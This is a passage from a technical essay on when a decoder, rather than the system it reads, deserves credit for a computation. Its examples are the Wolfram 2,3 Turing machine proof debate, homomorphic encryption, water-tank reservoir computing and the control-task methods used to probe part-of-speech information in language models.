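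Scientific American's *Simplest Turing machine proof takes a Fermat's-last-theorem turn* reported that the logician Martin Davis, who sat on the prize committee, described the issue as whether the universality comes from the machine's simple actions or from the program. Smith had anticipated this problem and argued that the process that writes his tape is not itself universal, so the universality can't come entirely from the tape. This is the same kind of safeguard as Aaronson's.

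### Restarts, stacks and shared credit

Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected that Smith's definition of universality let someone restart the machine by hand. He compared this with the DARPA Grand Challenge, a driverless car race that barred teams from helping their cars along the way.

Restarts matter because they can turn a machine that isn't a universal computer into one. A two-state, three-symbol machine limited to 10 squares of tape has at most 2 × 10 × 3¹⁰ = 1,180,980 configurations. If it is still running after that many steps, it must be repeating itself, so the rest of its run is predictable. A machine with a larger table is just as predictable if its tape has a fixed length. But suppose a person restarts such a machine on a longer tape whenever it runs out of room. With a suitable table, the two together can run any program, even though the person only supplies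 the tape and restarts the machine.

Hearn (2007), in *2,3 Turing machine proof controversy*, replied that Smith's construction has no restarts, only a single run from an infinite starting tape. Pratt (2007), in the same thread, accepted this reading, though he still hadn't found where Smith says so explicitly in his paper. The argument was partly about who had checked the proof. Pratt (2007), in *Smallest universal machine*, quoted Davis as saying that, as far as he knew, no committee member had vouched for it. Zenil (2007) replied on the same list that the committee's job was to support the reviewers on technical points, and that nobody had expected its members to go through the details. According to Scientific American, the reviewers were mainly three people on Wolfram Research's payroll. The journal *Complex Systems* published the proof in 2020.

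Two devices that are each too weak to be universal can be universal together, so even if the proof is correct, a weak tape-writer doesn't show that the machine does all the computation. The standard example uses stacks, which are memories that give access only to the most recent item. A machine with a finite table and one stack can check whether the brackets in a formula match by adding an item for each opening bracket and removing one for each closing bracket. It can't check whether a string has equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in that order, because matching the b's against the a's empties the stack before the c's arrive.

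With two stacks, the machine can do anything a Turing machine can. One stack holds the part of the tape to the left of the head, with the nearest square on top, and the other holds the rest. To move right, the machine transfers the top symbol of the right-hand stack to the left-hand one. Someone who called the second stack "the encoding" could truthfully say that the encoding isn't universal and that the whole system is, but the one-stack machine still wouldn't be universal.

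Two devices can compute together what neither can compute alone, even if one finishes before the other starts, as Smith's tape-writer does, instead of exchanging symbols at every step, as the two stacks do. Suppose a tape begins with a program, followed by every possible string of symbols in order of length. A checking device goes along the tape and tests whether each string is a complete and correct record of the program's run, without using more squares than the program and the string occupy. It finishes each string within a predictable time. If the program ever stops, its record is somewhere on the tape, so the checker will find it and, with it, the program's result. Neither device could do this alone, because the tape-writer only counts through the strings and the checker would have nothing to check on a blank tape.

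None of this refutes Smith's theorem that the machine and his kind of tape can together run any program. The tape-writer can't do this without the machine, and Smith's proof doesn't settle whether the machine could do it without the infinite pattern. Aaronson's rule correctly implies that the machine does some of the computing, but not that it does all of it. When each of two devices is useless without the other, there may be no sensible way to say how much of the computing each one does.

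The computer scientist John McCarthy thought in the 1950s that the smallest universal machine would reveal something about the nature of computation. *The Aaronson $25.00 Prize*, a post on Aaronson's blog, reproduces a comment in which McCarthy looked back on that hope with regret. The dispute over Smith's proof suggests one reason for disappointment, since a smaller table is less impressive if a more elaborate starting tape makes up for it.

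### Computing on encrypted numbers

Cryptographers also have to stop a decoder from doing the computation, but for a practical reason. Fully homomorphic encryption lets one party compute on another party's data without decrypting it. For example, a hospital could send encrypted records to a company with large computers. The company would run a statistical program on the records and return an encrypted result that only the hospital can read. In 2009, Craig Gentry announced the first method that works for arbitrary computations.

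A simplified version of a scheme that Marten van Dijk, Gentry and colleagues published in 2010 shows how this is possible. The secret key is an odd number, here 101. To encrypt a bit, one picks a small random number, odd for 1 and even for 0, and adds a random multiple of 101. To decrypt, one divides by 101 and checks whether the remainder is odd.

Suppose 1 becomes 5 + 7 × 101 = 712, and 0 becomes 6 + 5 × 101 = 511. Someone without the key can add these to get 1,223. The remainder when this is divided by 101 is 11, which is odd, so the sum decrypts to 1, the XOR of the two bits. Multiplying the two encrypted numbers gives 363,832, whose remainder is 30, which is even, so the product decrypts to 0, the AND of the two bits. XOR and AND, together with the constant 1, are enough to build any function of bits, so in principle any program of fixed length can run this way.

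The remainders grow, however. Multiplying 363,832 by 712 should give a remainder of 30 × 5 = 150, but 150 is more than 101, so the actual remainder is 49. Because 49 is odd, the result decrypts to 1 when the right answer is 0. Gentry solved this by having the company run the decryption procedure under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the key. This produces a fresh encryption of the same bit with a small remainder, and the company never sees the bit. It works only if decryption is simple enough to finish before the remainders get too large.

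The definition so far allows the company to cheat. It could send back the hospital's encrypted records with a copy of the statistical program attached, and define "decryption" as decrypting the records and then running the program on them. This trivial scheme always gives the right answer and keeps the data secret from the company, but the hospital does all the work. Cryptographers exclude it with a condition called compactness, which says that the work needed to decrypt a result may depend on the scheme's level of security and the length of the result, but not on how long the computation took. Decrypting the result of a trillion-step program therefore takes no more work than decrypting a result of the same length from a ten-step program.

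Like Aaronson's rule, compactness limits what the translator may do, but it is stricter in one respect. A translator with a small working memory can still do more work on longer problems, while the compact decrypter's work has a fixed limit however long the computation is. For a short computation, that limit may be high enough for the decrypter to do all of it. Dividing by 101 takes more work than an XOR, so the amount of work decryption takes doesn't by itself show that the company computed the XOR of the hospital's two bits.

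Other evidence shows that it did. The decrypter receives only the sum, and the remainder 11 could have come from 5 + 6 (bits 1 and 0) or from 4 + 7 (bits 0 and 1). The decrypter therefore can't have recovered the original bits and computed their XOR itself, as the lookup table did with network A.

### With the key and without it

Decryption is quick with the key, but cryptographers believe that without it, decryption would take longer than anyone could wait, provided the numbers are much larger than in the example. How long it takes to decode the company's results therefore depends heavily on whether the reader has the key. Aaronson raised this puzzle in his essay on complexity and philosophy. He notes that the output would look like gibberish to the person who computed it, though someone with the key could understand it and even recognise it as correct. He asks what this implies for debates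 about the meaning of computations, but doesn't answer the question there and hopes that others will take it up.

The number of steps needed to decrypt with the key is the better guide to what deserves credit for the computation. Counting a decoder's steps is meant to show whether it could have computed the answer itself, and a decrypter limited to a small, fixed number of steps couldn't have done so for a long computation. The hospital also chooses its key before it picks a program or sees any result, so the key contains no information about the answers. Whoever writes the waterfall's chess labels, by contrast, has to know the chess moves first.

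When a task has many more yes-or-no answers than the key has bits, it is very unlikely that any key would decode a random output to the right answers. Suppose the key has 10,000 bits and the task has 20,000 answers. Each key would then have a chance of about 1 in 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ of decoding a random output correctly. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ keys, so the chance that any of them works is at most about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. But a short decoder could still work out the answers itself, as a few lines of code can factor a number by trying every divisor. Compactness excludes such a decoder by limiting its running time, so the argument needs limits on both key length and running time.

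The computation needed without the key instead measures how hard it is to find the decoder. Aaronson's essay presents a theorem by Leslie Valiant that helps to separate the two quantities. Suppose a learner has |H| possible rules to choose from, one of them correct, and finds a rule that fits m random labelled examples. If m = (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ the rule will be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases. For 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ keys, an error rate of 1% and a failure probability of 0.1%, this comes to about 694,000 examples. In a public-key version, anyone can encrypt bits of their choosing, so labelled examples are very easy to make. But the theorem doesn't show how to find the rule, and if the encryption is secure, no feasible search will find it.

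The decoder therefore runs quickly and has a short description, and a manageable number of examples would be enough to identify it. But any probe a researcher could feasibly train on the company's numbers would do no better than chance. Nobody has reason to think that ordinary training encrypts a network's activations in this way. The example still shows that when a trained probe fails, the network may be computing the property in a form the probe's training couldn't find.

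An outsider without the key can't read the values but can see much of the algorithm. The company knows which program it is running, and each XOR or AND corresponds to an addition or multiplication of encrypted numbers. If someone replaced 712 with an encryption of 0 before the final steps, the result would change just as the algorithm predicts. Anyone could make this swap, though only the person with the key could check the change. So the machine's causal structure, on which both Chalmers's account and causal abstraction rely, is visible without the key.

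Suppose the hospital loses its key the day after the company finishes. It is more natural to say that the machines computed the statistics and nobody can use the result than to say that they never computed them. Some people will still feel that a computation nobody can read isn't really a computation, but that view implies that losing the key changed what the company's machines did the day before.

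### The water tank

In 2003 Chrisantha Fernando and Sampsa Sojakka, of the University of Sussex, used a tank of water to help a very simple program recognise patterns. *Analogue and Physical Reservoir Computing Using Water Waves* (Maksymov, 2023) explains the idea they drew on, now called reservoir computing. Recurrent neural networks, whose units feed back into one another, were hard to train at the time. Some researchers avoided the problem by giving the recurrent network, called the reservoir, random connections and training only a final layer that takes a weighted sum of its activations. Training that layer requires solving one set of linear equations. One group called its reservoir a "liquid", by analogy with ripples on a pond, and Fernando and Sojakka used real water as theirs.

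The researchers suspended a transparent tank over an overhead projector and fitted it with four LEGO motors, according to the online catalogue *List of Physical Visualizations*. The motors shook the water in patterns that represented the input. Light passing through the ripples cast an image, which a camera recorded. The researchers filtered the recording and fed the pixels to a perceptron, the kind of linear threshold decoder that fails on XOR when it reads the two bits directly.

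With the water, the perceptron solved XOR because waves from different motors interfere, which makes some of the pixels depend on the combination of the two inputs. Fernando and Sojakka admitted that 700 extra dimensions were far more than XOR needs. They then turned 20 recordings each of one person saying "zero" and "one" into motor frequencies. One perceptron read the sound data directly and classified 75% of the recordings correctly, and another read the water and classified about 99% correctly.

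The speech result is weaker than it looks, because the accuracies are for the training recordings. A linear reader with at least as many adjustable weights as examples can almost always fit any set of labels. There were only 40 recordings, so a near-perfect score might show only that the water produced a distinguishable pattern for each one. Showing that the water helps to separate the two words would require a test on new recordings.

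It is also unclear how much the water itself contributes. *Reservoir Computing Benchmarks* (2024), a tutorial review, notes that reading the output of the XOR experiment takes a lot of post-processing. Some of that processing could contribute to the answer. For instance, an edge-detecting filter responds wherever neighbouring pixels differ, and XOR is true exactly when its two inputs differ. Comparing the full apparatus with a perceptron on the raw input shows what the water, the camera and the filter contribute jointly. Isolating the water's contribution would also require a control that keeps the camera and the filter.

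The control without a reservoir also needs care, as a more recent XOR experiment shows. *Scalable platform enabling reservoir computing with nanoporous oxide memristors for image recognition* (2026) uses a reservoir of memristors, electronic components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. A single-layer perceptron trained on the four input pairs without the reservoir scored 50%, no better than guessing. With the reservoir's output currents, the same perceptron learned the task. The improvement is real, but the baseline is too low, because the best linear threshold without a reservoir gets three of the four XOR cases right, or 75%.

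### How much a linear reader can extract

If the reader is always linear, one can measure the reservoir's contribution without choosing a particular task. For a target z, which is some function of the inputs so far, the system's capacity is

C(z) = 1 − min ⟨(z − ẑ)²⟩ / ⟨z²⟩.

Here ẑ is the reader's weighted sum, the angle brackets mean an average over time, and the minimum is over all possible weights. A capacity of 1 means a linear reader can recover z perfectly, and 0 means it can't recover any of it.

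Dambre, Verstraeten and colleagues (2012) proved that the capacities for a complete set of uncorrelated targets add up to at most the number of linearly independent variables in the system's state. The sum equals that number if the system has fading memory, which roughly means that the effect of old inputs dies away. The limit can be explained geometrically by treating each function of the inputs as an arrow, with uncorrelated functions at right angles. A reader of N independent variables can produce only combinations of N arrows, which fill an N-dimensional space. The capacity for a target is the squared length of the shadow that its arrow, scaled to length 1, casts on this space. Over a complete set of perpendicular arrows, these squared lengths add up to at most N.

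The two networks from the XOR example illustrate this. If the bits a and b are written as +1 or −1, their XOR corresponds to the product ab. Every function of two bits is a constant plus a linear combination of a, b and ab, so these three targets form a complete set. Network A has capacity 1 for a, 1 for b and 0 for ab, which adds up to 2, the number of its hidden units. Network B has capacity 1 for each, for a total of 3. The extra unit of capacity is for XOR, which B computes and A doesn't.

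This measurement works only if the reader is fixed and simple. *Reconstructing the information processing capacity of physical systems from noisy observations* (2026) therefore rules out arbitrary post-processing and allows only a trainable linear readout. A lookup table on network A would recover ab perfectly, and the measurement would attribute ab to A even though the table computed it. With a linear reader, training can only choose among combinations that the system already makes available, so the total doesn't depend on what the reader learned.

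But a high total capacity doesn't mean that a system does anything difficult. *Neuromorphic Computing Based on Parametrically-Driven Oscillators and Frequency Combs* (2026) tests its method on a 20-step delay line, a device that only stores its last 20 inputs. The delay line's capacity should be exactly 20, and the measured value was 20.175. It reaches the limit without computing anything nonlinear. To find out whether a system does more than remember, one has to check which targets contribute to its capacity.

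The same researchers measured systems of driven oscillators with 256 independent dimensions. In the best regime the total capacity was about 160, and in a chaotic regime it was 5.5, or 2% of the limit. A chaotic system amplifies tiny differences in its starting state, so most of what can be read from its state has little to do with the recent inputs. Complicated motion, such as a waterfall's, is therefore no sign that a system is computing something useful.

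In Fernando and Sojakka's XOR experiment, the water and its optics combined the inputs nonlinearly, and the perceptron's weights picked out that combination. As with the wide random layer, the labels determined which function the weights picked out. If a linear readout can also recover the two input bits from the ripples, it can recover any other function of those bits. The tank makes XOR available to a linear readout, but it doesn't compute XOR in particular any more than it computes AND.

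### Whether the tank refutes Aaronson's conjecture

The tank helped a weak reader solve a problem that the reader couldn't solve alone. This doesn't refute Aaronson's conjecture that a waterfall can't help a chess program, because the conjecture compares programs with similar time and memory and doesn't restrict them to weighted sums. An ordinary computer can do an XOR in one instruction, while filtering even one 700-pixel image takes at least 700, so a program that ignores the tank needs much less computation than one that reads it. Software had also recognised spoken digits for decades before 2003.

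So the water's contribution depends on the reader. A perceptron needs something like the water to compute XOR, but a general-purpose computer doesn't. Aaronson's test uses general-purpose programs because the question about the waterfall was whether it plays chess in any sense at all. For claims about neural networks, the weaker reader is often the relevant one, since the next layer of a network can do only limited computation on the activations it receives.

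The tank does count against the broader claim that natural processes never save computation. Fernando and Sojakka point out that water produces complicated dynamics without using any computing time, while simulating realistic neurons takes a lot of it. A program that simulates n points on the surface for t steps needs at least n × t operations, whereas the water moves all its points at once. If a task required that many wave calculations, reading the tank could be faster than simulating it.

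Maksymov describes an analogue computer on which a researcher named Ishiguro modelled the height and flow of water in the North Sea. The decoding map was simple and did not change with the weather. The circuit, a grid of several tens of electronic nodes, did the calculation because its currents obey equations like those of flowing water. A waterfall could plausibly help with questions about flowing water for the same reason, but nobody has found a similar connection between falling water and chess.

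## Reading parts of speech out of a language model: control tasks and the objection to them

Part-of-speech tagging means labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb, an adjective and so on. A word list isn't quite enough, because "blind" is an adjective in "love is blind" and a verb in "greed can blind love". Researchers often used this task to study what language networks learn about grammar, usually with probes. Barez and colleagues write that such work flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a large catalogue of properties that can be decoded from activations.

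To train a probe, a researcher freezes the weights of a trained language model, runs it on sentences whose words people have tagged by part of speech, and stores the vector of activations that one layer produces at each word. The probe is a small classifier that takes one of these vectors and assigns a probability to each tag. Training adjusts the probe's weights to lower its cross-entropy, the average of −log q, where q is the probability the probe gave to the correct tag. The researcher then counts how often the tag the probe rated most probable is correct on new sentences.

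A probe that is nearly always right may have learned to tag parts of speech itself, since it was trained on tens of thousands of tagged sentences. It may need the network only to identify the words in the sentence, much as the lookup table on network A needed only the two input bits. The probe's accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that the network has learned parts of speech.

### An untrained network that tags well

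Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared networks trained on different tasks, including translation from English to German and predicting the next word. All of them were LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that reads a sentence word by word and updates a running state. For comparison, they also probed an LSTM with random weights. The probe was the same each time, a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, and it learned from newspaper text with 45 possible tags. This is how often it chose the right tag, in percent:

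| Share of the tagged sentences used for training | Each word's most frequent tag | Probe on the untrained network | Probe on the best trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

The second column comes from a word list, made without a network, that gives each word the tag it had most often in the training sentences. The list is right nine times out of ten. When the decoding map was trained on all the data, an untrained network came within about three points of the best trained one. With 1% of the data, the untrained network fell below the word list, while the best trained network lost only about two points.

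Zhang and Bowman note that probing a random network resembles reservoir computing, the technique that Fernando and Sojakka tried with a tank of water. The random LSTM mixes information about neighbouring words into its state, and a probe with enough examples can memorise which combinations of words go with which tags. They tested this explanation by training probes to name a nearby word from the state at a given position. The untrained LSTM did better at this than every trained one. The trained networks tag better even though probes recover neighbouring words less accurately from their states, so memorised word combinations can't explain their advantage.

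So training adds something, but the untrained score suggests that the probe's share of the 97% could still be large.

### Random tags for every word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can learn on its own. They kept the sentences and the network but replaced the real tags with random ones, giving each distinct word a single tag that it keeps wherever it occurs. "Dog" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence, and "ran" as an adjective. They drew the random tags in the same proportions as the real ones, so that guessing is about equally hard on both tasks.

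No rule of grammar predicts these tags. A probe can get "dog" right only if it saw "dog" in training and can recognise it again from the activations. The best possible accuracy is therefore roughly the share of test words that also occur in the training sentences, plus some lucky guesses. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and they define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

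A probe with high selectivity is good at tagging and bad at memorising arbitrary tags, so its success on the real task is better evidence about the network. They ran the experiment on ELMo, a language network from 2018 built from LSTMs that read each sentence in both directions. ELMo is now a historical system, but these figures shaped how people use probes. On its first LSTM layer they were, in percent:

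| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, first of 10 units | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

Adding a hidden layer to the linear probe raised its accuracy by 0.1 points on real part-of-speech tags and by 21.6 points on randomly assigned ones. (Some differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding.) The larger probe could learn an arbitrary tag for each word almost as well as the real parts of speech, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real ones does little to distinguish a network that has learned grammar from one that only preserves the identity of each word.

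The linear probe also memorised a great deal, giving the right random tag to 71% of the words, though people often choose linear probes because they consider them too weak to learn a task themselves. The probes in the fourth and fifth rows have the same number of weights apart from bias terms, and differ only in that one replaces negative numbers with zero in its hidden layer. Their accuracy on the random tags differed by 16.6 points, so the number of weights is a poor guide to what a probe can memorise. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain probes, didn't reliably help.

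The probes also made different mistakes. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the probe with a hidden layer often labelled "Systems" a plural proper noun instead of a singular one. The linear probe did this much less. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the larger probe detected separate signs that the word was part of a name and that it ended in a plural "s", and combined them itself. If so, the probe computed an AND of two properties that the network represented separately, and a reader of the results would have wrongly attributed that computation to the network.

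### What selectivity can be compared with

Selectivity changed the picture of ELMo's two layers. Hewitt and Liang also probed an untrained LSTM, which read the same word vectors as ELMo but had random weights. The results for the linear probe were:

| Activations | Real tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 |

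The probe's part-of-speech accuracy is barely higher on the second layer than on the untrained network, but the same probe learned random tags much less well from the second layer (about 65%, against 76% for the untrained network). Word identity is harder to read there, so Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe must get its part-of-speech accuracy from something else that training put into the activations, which the part-of-speech accuracies alone might not reveal.

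This inference is reasonable, but a layer's selectivity can also rise because word identity is harder to read from that layer. High selectivity is evidence about parts of speech only because accuracy on the real tags stayed nearly the same.

Selectivity is hard to compare between tasks too. Hewitt and Liang also tested a task in which the probe must find each word's grammatical parent, the word it depends on. As a control, they randomly assigned each word type one of three behaviours: pointing to itself, to the first word or to the last word. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, for a selectivity of −0.7. But in the control the probe has to learn one of three options per word type, whereas in the real task it has to pick out the right word from the whole sentence. A selectivity near zero on this task therefore needn't mean what it would for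 tagging.

Another difficulty is that the control score depends on the network as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model itself. This probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones, although other tests in the paper suggested that it was the least able to learn a task by itself. The activations can't contain the random tags, which is why success on them is usually credited to the probe, but they do contain the word identities that the probe needs to look the tags up. So a higher control score can mean a stronger probe or activations from which words are easier to recognise.

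### No more information than the sentence

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) raised a more basic objection. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a successful probe shows that the activations encode linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues replied that, in terms of information, these are the same thing.

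They treat probing as an attempt to measure mutual information. Let T be the tag of a word, and let R be the network's activation vector at that word. The entropy H(T) is the average uncertainty about the tag before one has seen anything, measured in bits. The conditional entropy H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal reader of the activations. The mutual information is the difference,

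I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

Nobody can compute this information exactly, because nobody has the ideal reader. But a probe's cross-entropy is never lower than H(T | R), so subtracting the cross-entropy from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information. The lower the cross-entropy, the tighter the bound. If the aim is to measure information, one should therefore use the probe that gives the tightest bound, however complex, and there is no reason to prefer a linear one.

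The trouble is that we already know the answer. The data-processing inequality is a theorem of information theory which holds that processing can't create information. If the network computes R from the sentence S by a fixed rule, then

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).

Can the activations contain less than the sentence? Only if the network discards something. Pimentel and colleagues assume that no two sentences, and no two positions within a sentence, produce exactly the same vector. This is a mild assumption. There are only countably many sentences, while a vector of real numbers can take uncountably many values, so an exact coincidence is very unlikely even for randomly chosen vectors. Under this assumption the vector determines the sentence, somebody could in principle recover the sentence from it, and the two quantities are equal:

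I(T; R) = I(T; S).

The result holds for BERT, for an untrained copy of BERT, and for any other system that gives every sentence a distinct state. A perfect probe would extract the same number of bits from all of them. That number depends on English and the tagging scheme, not on the network.

The two XOR networks are a small example of this. If the four inputs are equally likely, XOR has an entropy of one bit. Network B's activations determine the XOR, so they carry one bit of information about it. Network A only copies the two input bits, but the copies also determine the XOR, so A's activations carry one bit too. The mutual information is therefore the same for the network that computes XOR and the one that doesn't.

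### The waterfall in bits

This is the same argument as the waterfall argument. Aaronson's waterfall is reversible, so its final state contains all the information there is about the best chess move, just as BERT's activations contain all the information the sentence has about the tag. A decoder of unlimited complexity can extract the move or the tag.

Putnam's proof has the same structure. He needed only that the rock's states never repeat, and Pimentel and colleagues need only that the network's vectors are never identical. In both cases, any system that has a different state for each situation meets the condition, and the map from states to answers supplies everything else.

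Putnam used his result to argue against functionalism, whereas Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the amount of information in a representation was the wrong thing to look for. Information-theoretic measures don't account for the computation needed to extract a property, so one that takes a thousand steps to work out counts as fully present from the beginning. Aaronson's rule that the translator must be too weak to solve the problem itself is one way to take those steps into account.

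The probe is more constrained than Putnam's map in one respect. It has to tag sentences that weren't in its training data, so nobody could write it down by listing what happened on one occasion. This rules out tables of answers, but not a decoder that has learned how to tag.

### Control functions, and BERT's small lead

Pimentel and colleagues still wanted a baseline, so they proposed control functions. Hewitt and Liang had randomised the tags and left the activations alone. A control function leaves the tags alone and replaces the activations with something that contains less. For tagging, it replaces the vector for a word in its sentence with a fixed vector for that word, which removes the context. The gain is the information lost in this step:

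gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R),

where c(R) is the replacement vector.

Suppose one word in ten is ambiguous in the way "blind" is, with two equally frequent tags, and the sentence always settles which tag is right. Every other word has only one tag. Someone who knows only the word has an average of 0.1 bits of uncertainty about its tag, and someone who also knows the sentence has none. The gain is therefore 0.1 bits for BERT, for an untrained copy of it, and for a tape recorder that stores the sentence and the word's position in it. With perfect probes, the gain measures how much context matters for tagging in a given language.

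The researchers nonetheless measured it with real probes, for a multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages. For each measurement they trained 50 probes of varying size and depth and kept the best on validation data. They used two controls. One was fastText, a standard set of fixed word vectors built from large amounts of text. The other was a "one-hot" vector, which marks which word in the vocabulary is present and gives nothing else. The table shows five of the languages, in bits:

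| Language | Tag entropy | Left after reading BERT | Left after reading fastText | BERT's gain over fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 (8.8%) |
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 (4.4%) |
| Czech | 3.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 (0.5%) |
| Basque | 3.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 (−2.0%) |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 (−4.2%) |

The gain was negative in six of the eleven languages and never exceeded 9% of the tag entropy. On labelling the grammatical relation between two words, a task that depends more on context, BERT's gain was positive in every language but reached at most 12%, in English. Pimentel and colleagues read this as a sign that most words are not very ambiguous and that part-of-speech tagging is a poor test of what a contextual network has learned. Zhang and Bowman's word list, which was right 89.9% of the time, supports this reading.

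A negative gain is impossible in theory, because BERT's vector determines the word and so contains everything the fixed vector does. The negative numbers appear because the probes are imperfect. If each probe's shortfall is the amount by which its cross-entropy exceeds that of an ideal reader, then

measured gain = true gain + shortfall with fastText − shortfall with BERT.

Pimentel and colleagues explain that, in Basque and Turkish, the probe learned to use fastText's vectors so much better than BERT's that the difference outweighed whatever context added.

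The one-hot and fastText controls differ for the same reason. A one-hot vector identifies the word exactly, so an ideal probe would do at least as well with it as with fastText, but the real probes did far worse. In Tamil, 1.57 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech remained with one-hot vectors, compared with 0.47 with fastText. A one-hot vector is useless for a word that never occurred in training, whereas fastText gives similar vectors to related words, so the probe can generalise. The measurement was meant to show how much information the vectors contain, but its largest differences come from how easily a probe can learn to use that information.

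Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this. They suggest that researchers study "ease of extraction" instead of information or probe size. They don't define it, but they warn that it is more complicated than counting a probe's layers.

### The case against random tags

They also criticised control tasks directly. The best possible solution to the control task needs no training. It is a dictionary that returns the tag a word had in the training data and, for a new word, the most common tag. Its accuracy is

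1 − (share of test words that are new) × (error rate when one always guesses the most common tag).

If 3% of the test words are new and the most common tag is right 15% of the time, the dictionary scores 1 − 0.03 × 0.85, or about 97.5%. Choosing probes by selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising each word's tag. Pimentel and colleagues object that a large part of knowing a language is having memorised its words. They add that the random tags don't resemble language, because each word has only one tag, which removes the ambiguity that makes tagging interesting.

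Hewitt and Liang saw the larger probe's mistake in the "Systems" example as a sign that it was less faithful to the network. Pimentel and colleagues answer that the larger probe makes fewer mistakes overall, so it is less likely to mislead anyone about what the activations contain.

If the question is what information the activations contain, this reply is correct, and selectivity is the wrong tool. But Hewitt and Liang were asking how much of the tagging the probe does, and a probe that makes fewer mistakes may be doing more of it. Pimentel and colleagues' own theorem is the best reason to keep asking Hewitt and Liang's question, since it shows that the question about information has the same answer for every network.

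### Two controls that leave the same remainder

Could both sides have been measuring the same thing? Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argued that they were. They start by splitting the probe's cross-entropy into parts:

cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T; R) + K,

where K is the probe's shortfall compared with an ideal reader (formally, a Kullback–Leibler divergence). H(T) is fixed. A low cross-entropy can therefore come from a large I(T; R), meaning that the activations are rich in information about the tag, or from a small K, meaning that the probe has learned the task well. This, they argue, is exactly Hewitt and Liang's distinction, so the distinction is legitimate after all.

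They then write selectivity as a difference between cross-entropies instead of accuracies, and do the same for Pimentel and colleagues' gain. Both results equal the mutual information plus constants and a difference between two shortfalls. They conclude that randomising the tags and randomising the activations are equivalent ways to control a probe.

One step in this derivation doesn't fit Hewitt and Liang's experiment. Zhu and Rudzicz assume that the random tags are independent of the activations. But a word's random tag depends only on the word, and the activations identify the word, which is how a probe could get 92.8% of the random tags right. The derivation can be repaired. On the control task an ideal reader who knows the random dictionary has no uncertainty at all, so the cross-entropy is just the shortfall on random tags, K_random. On the real task it is H(T | R) + K_real. Subtracting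 gives

selectivity in bits = K_random − K_real − H(T | R).

If the activations preserve the sentence, H(T | R) is the same for every network, so selectivity varies only through K_random − K_real, which measures how much harder it is for this probe to learn random tags than real ones from these activations. The shortfalls are therefore the useful part of selectivity, though Zhu and Rudzicz describe them as errors that should cancel out. If they did cancel, selectivity would measure only the ambiguity of the language, which is the same for every network. The shortfalls are also the useful part of the gain, since its true value describes the language, while the two shortfalls describe how easily a probe can learn from BERT and from fixed word vectors.

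Their experiment supports the equivalence less strongly than they suggest. They trained probes on multilingual BERT with more than 10,000 settings in English, French and Spanish, and ranked the settings by selectivity and by gain. The rank correlations were 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. They call this high agreement because accuracy and cross-entropy on the same control agreed no better, with correlations between 0.06 and 0.18. But that comparison mainly shows that accuracy and cross-entropy rank probes very differently. Their theorem relates the two controls when both are measured in cross-entropy, and the main results don't include that comparison.

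A year later, *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), by Pimentel and Cotterell, revised the theory that had caused the problem. They list three theorems about information that conflict with how machine learning works. Under one, processing never adds information. Under another, a set of examples adds none, because the theory assumes the reader already knows the true distribution. Their alternative considers a reader with limited prior knowledge who learns from a finite dataset, and a good representation can help such a reader. Others scored probes by codelength, as *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) did on Hewitt and Liang's data, or measured only the information that a limited family of decoders can use.

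### Control tasks in current work

Control tasks remained in use despite the criticisms. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses the original method unchanged, assigning a random tag to every distinct word in a tagged collection of African-language text and reporting selectivity alongside accuracy.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, extend control tasks to new kinds of property. They probe two language models, with about 410 million and 1 billion weights, at 19 stages of training for 12 properties, from parts of speech to how often one word follows another. For properties of word pairs or triples, the control assigns a random value to each pair or triple instead of each word. They measure what a linear probe can decode by its selectivity instead of its accuracy.

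They also subtract a control score from a measure of how much of the model's training signal lies along the directions in activation space that a probe uses. The training signal is the gradient, which shows how the model's error in predicting the next word would change if its activations changed slightly. If 8% of the signal lies along the directions for parts of speech, and the same number of random directions would capture 2%, the score is log₂(8/2) = 2. If the control probe's directions capture 4%, their score is 1, and the difference, which the paper calls Concept Energy, is also 1. The first clear peak in Concept Energy came before the fastest rise in selectivity for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and for 9 in the larger one.

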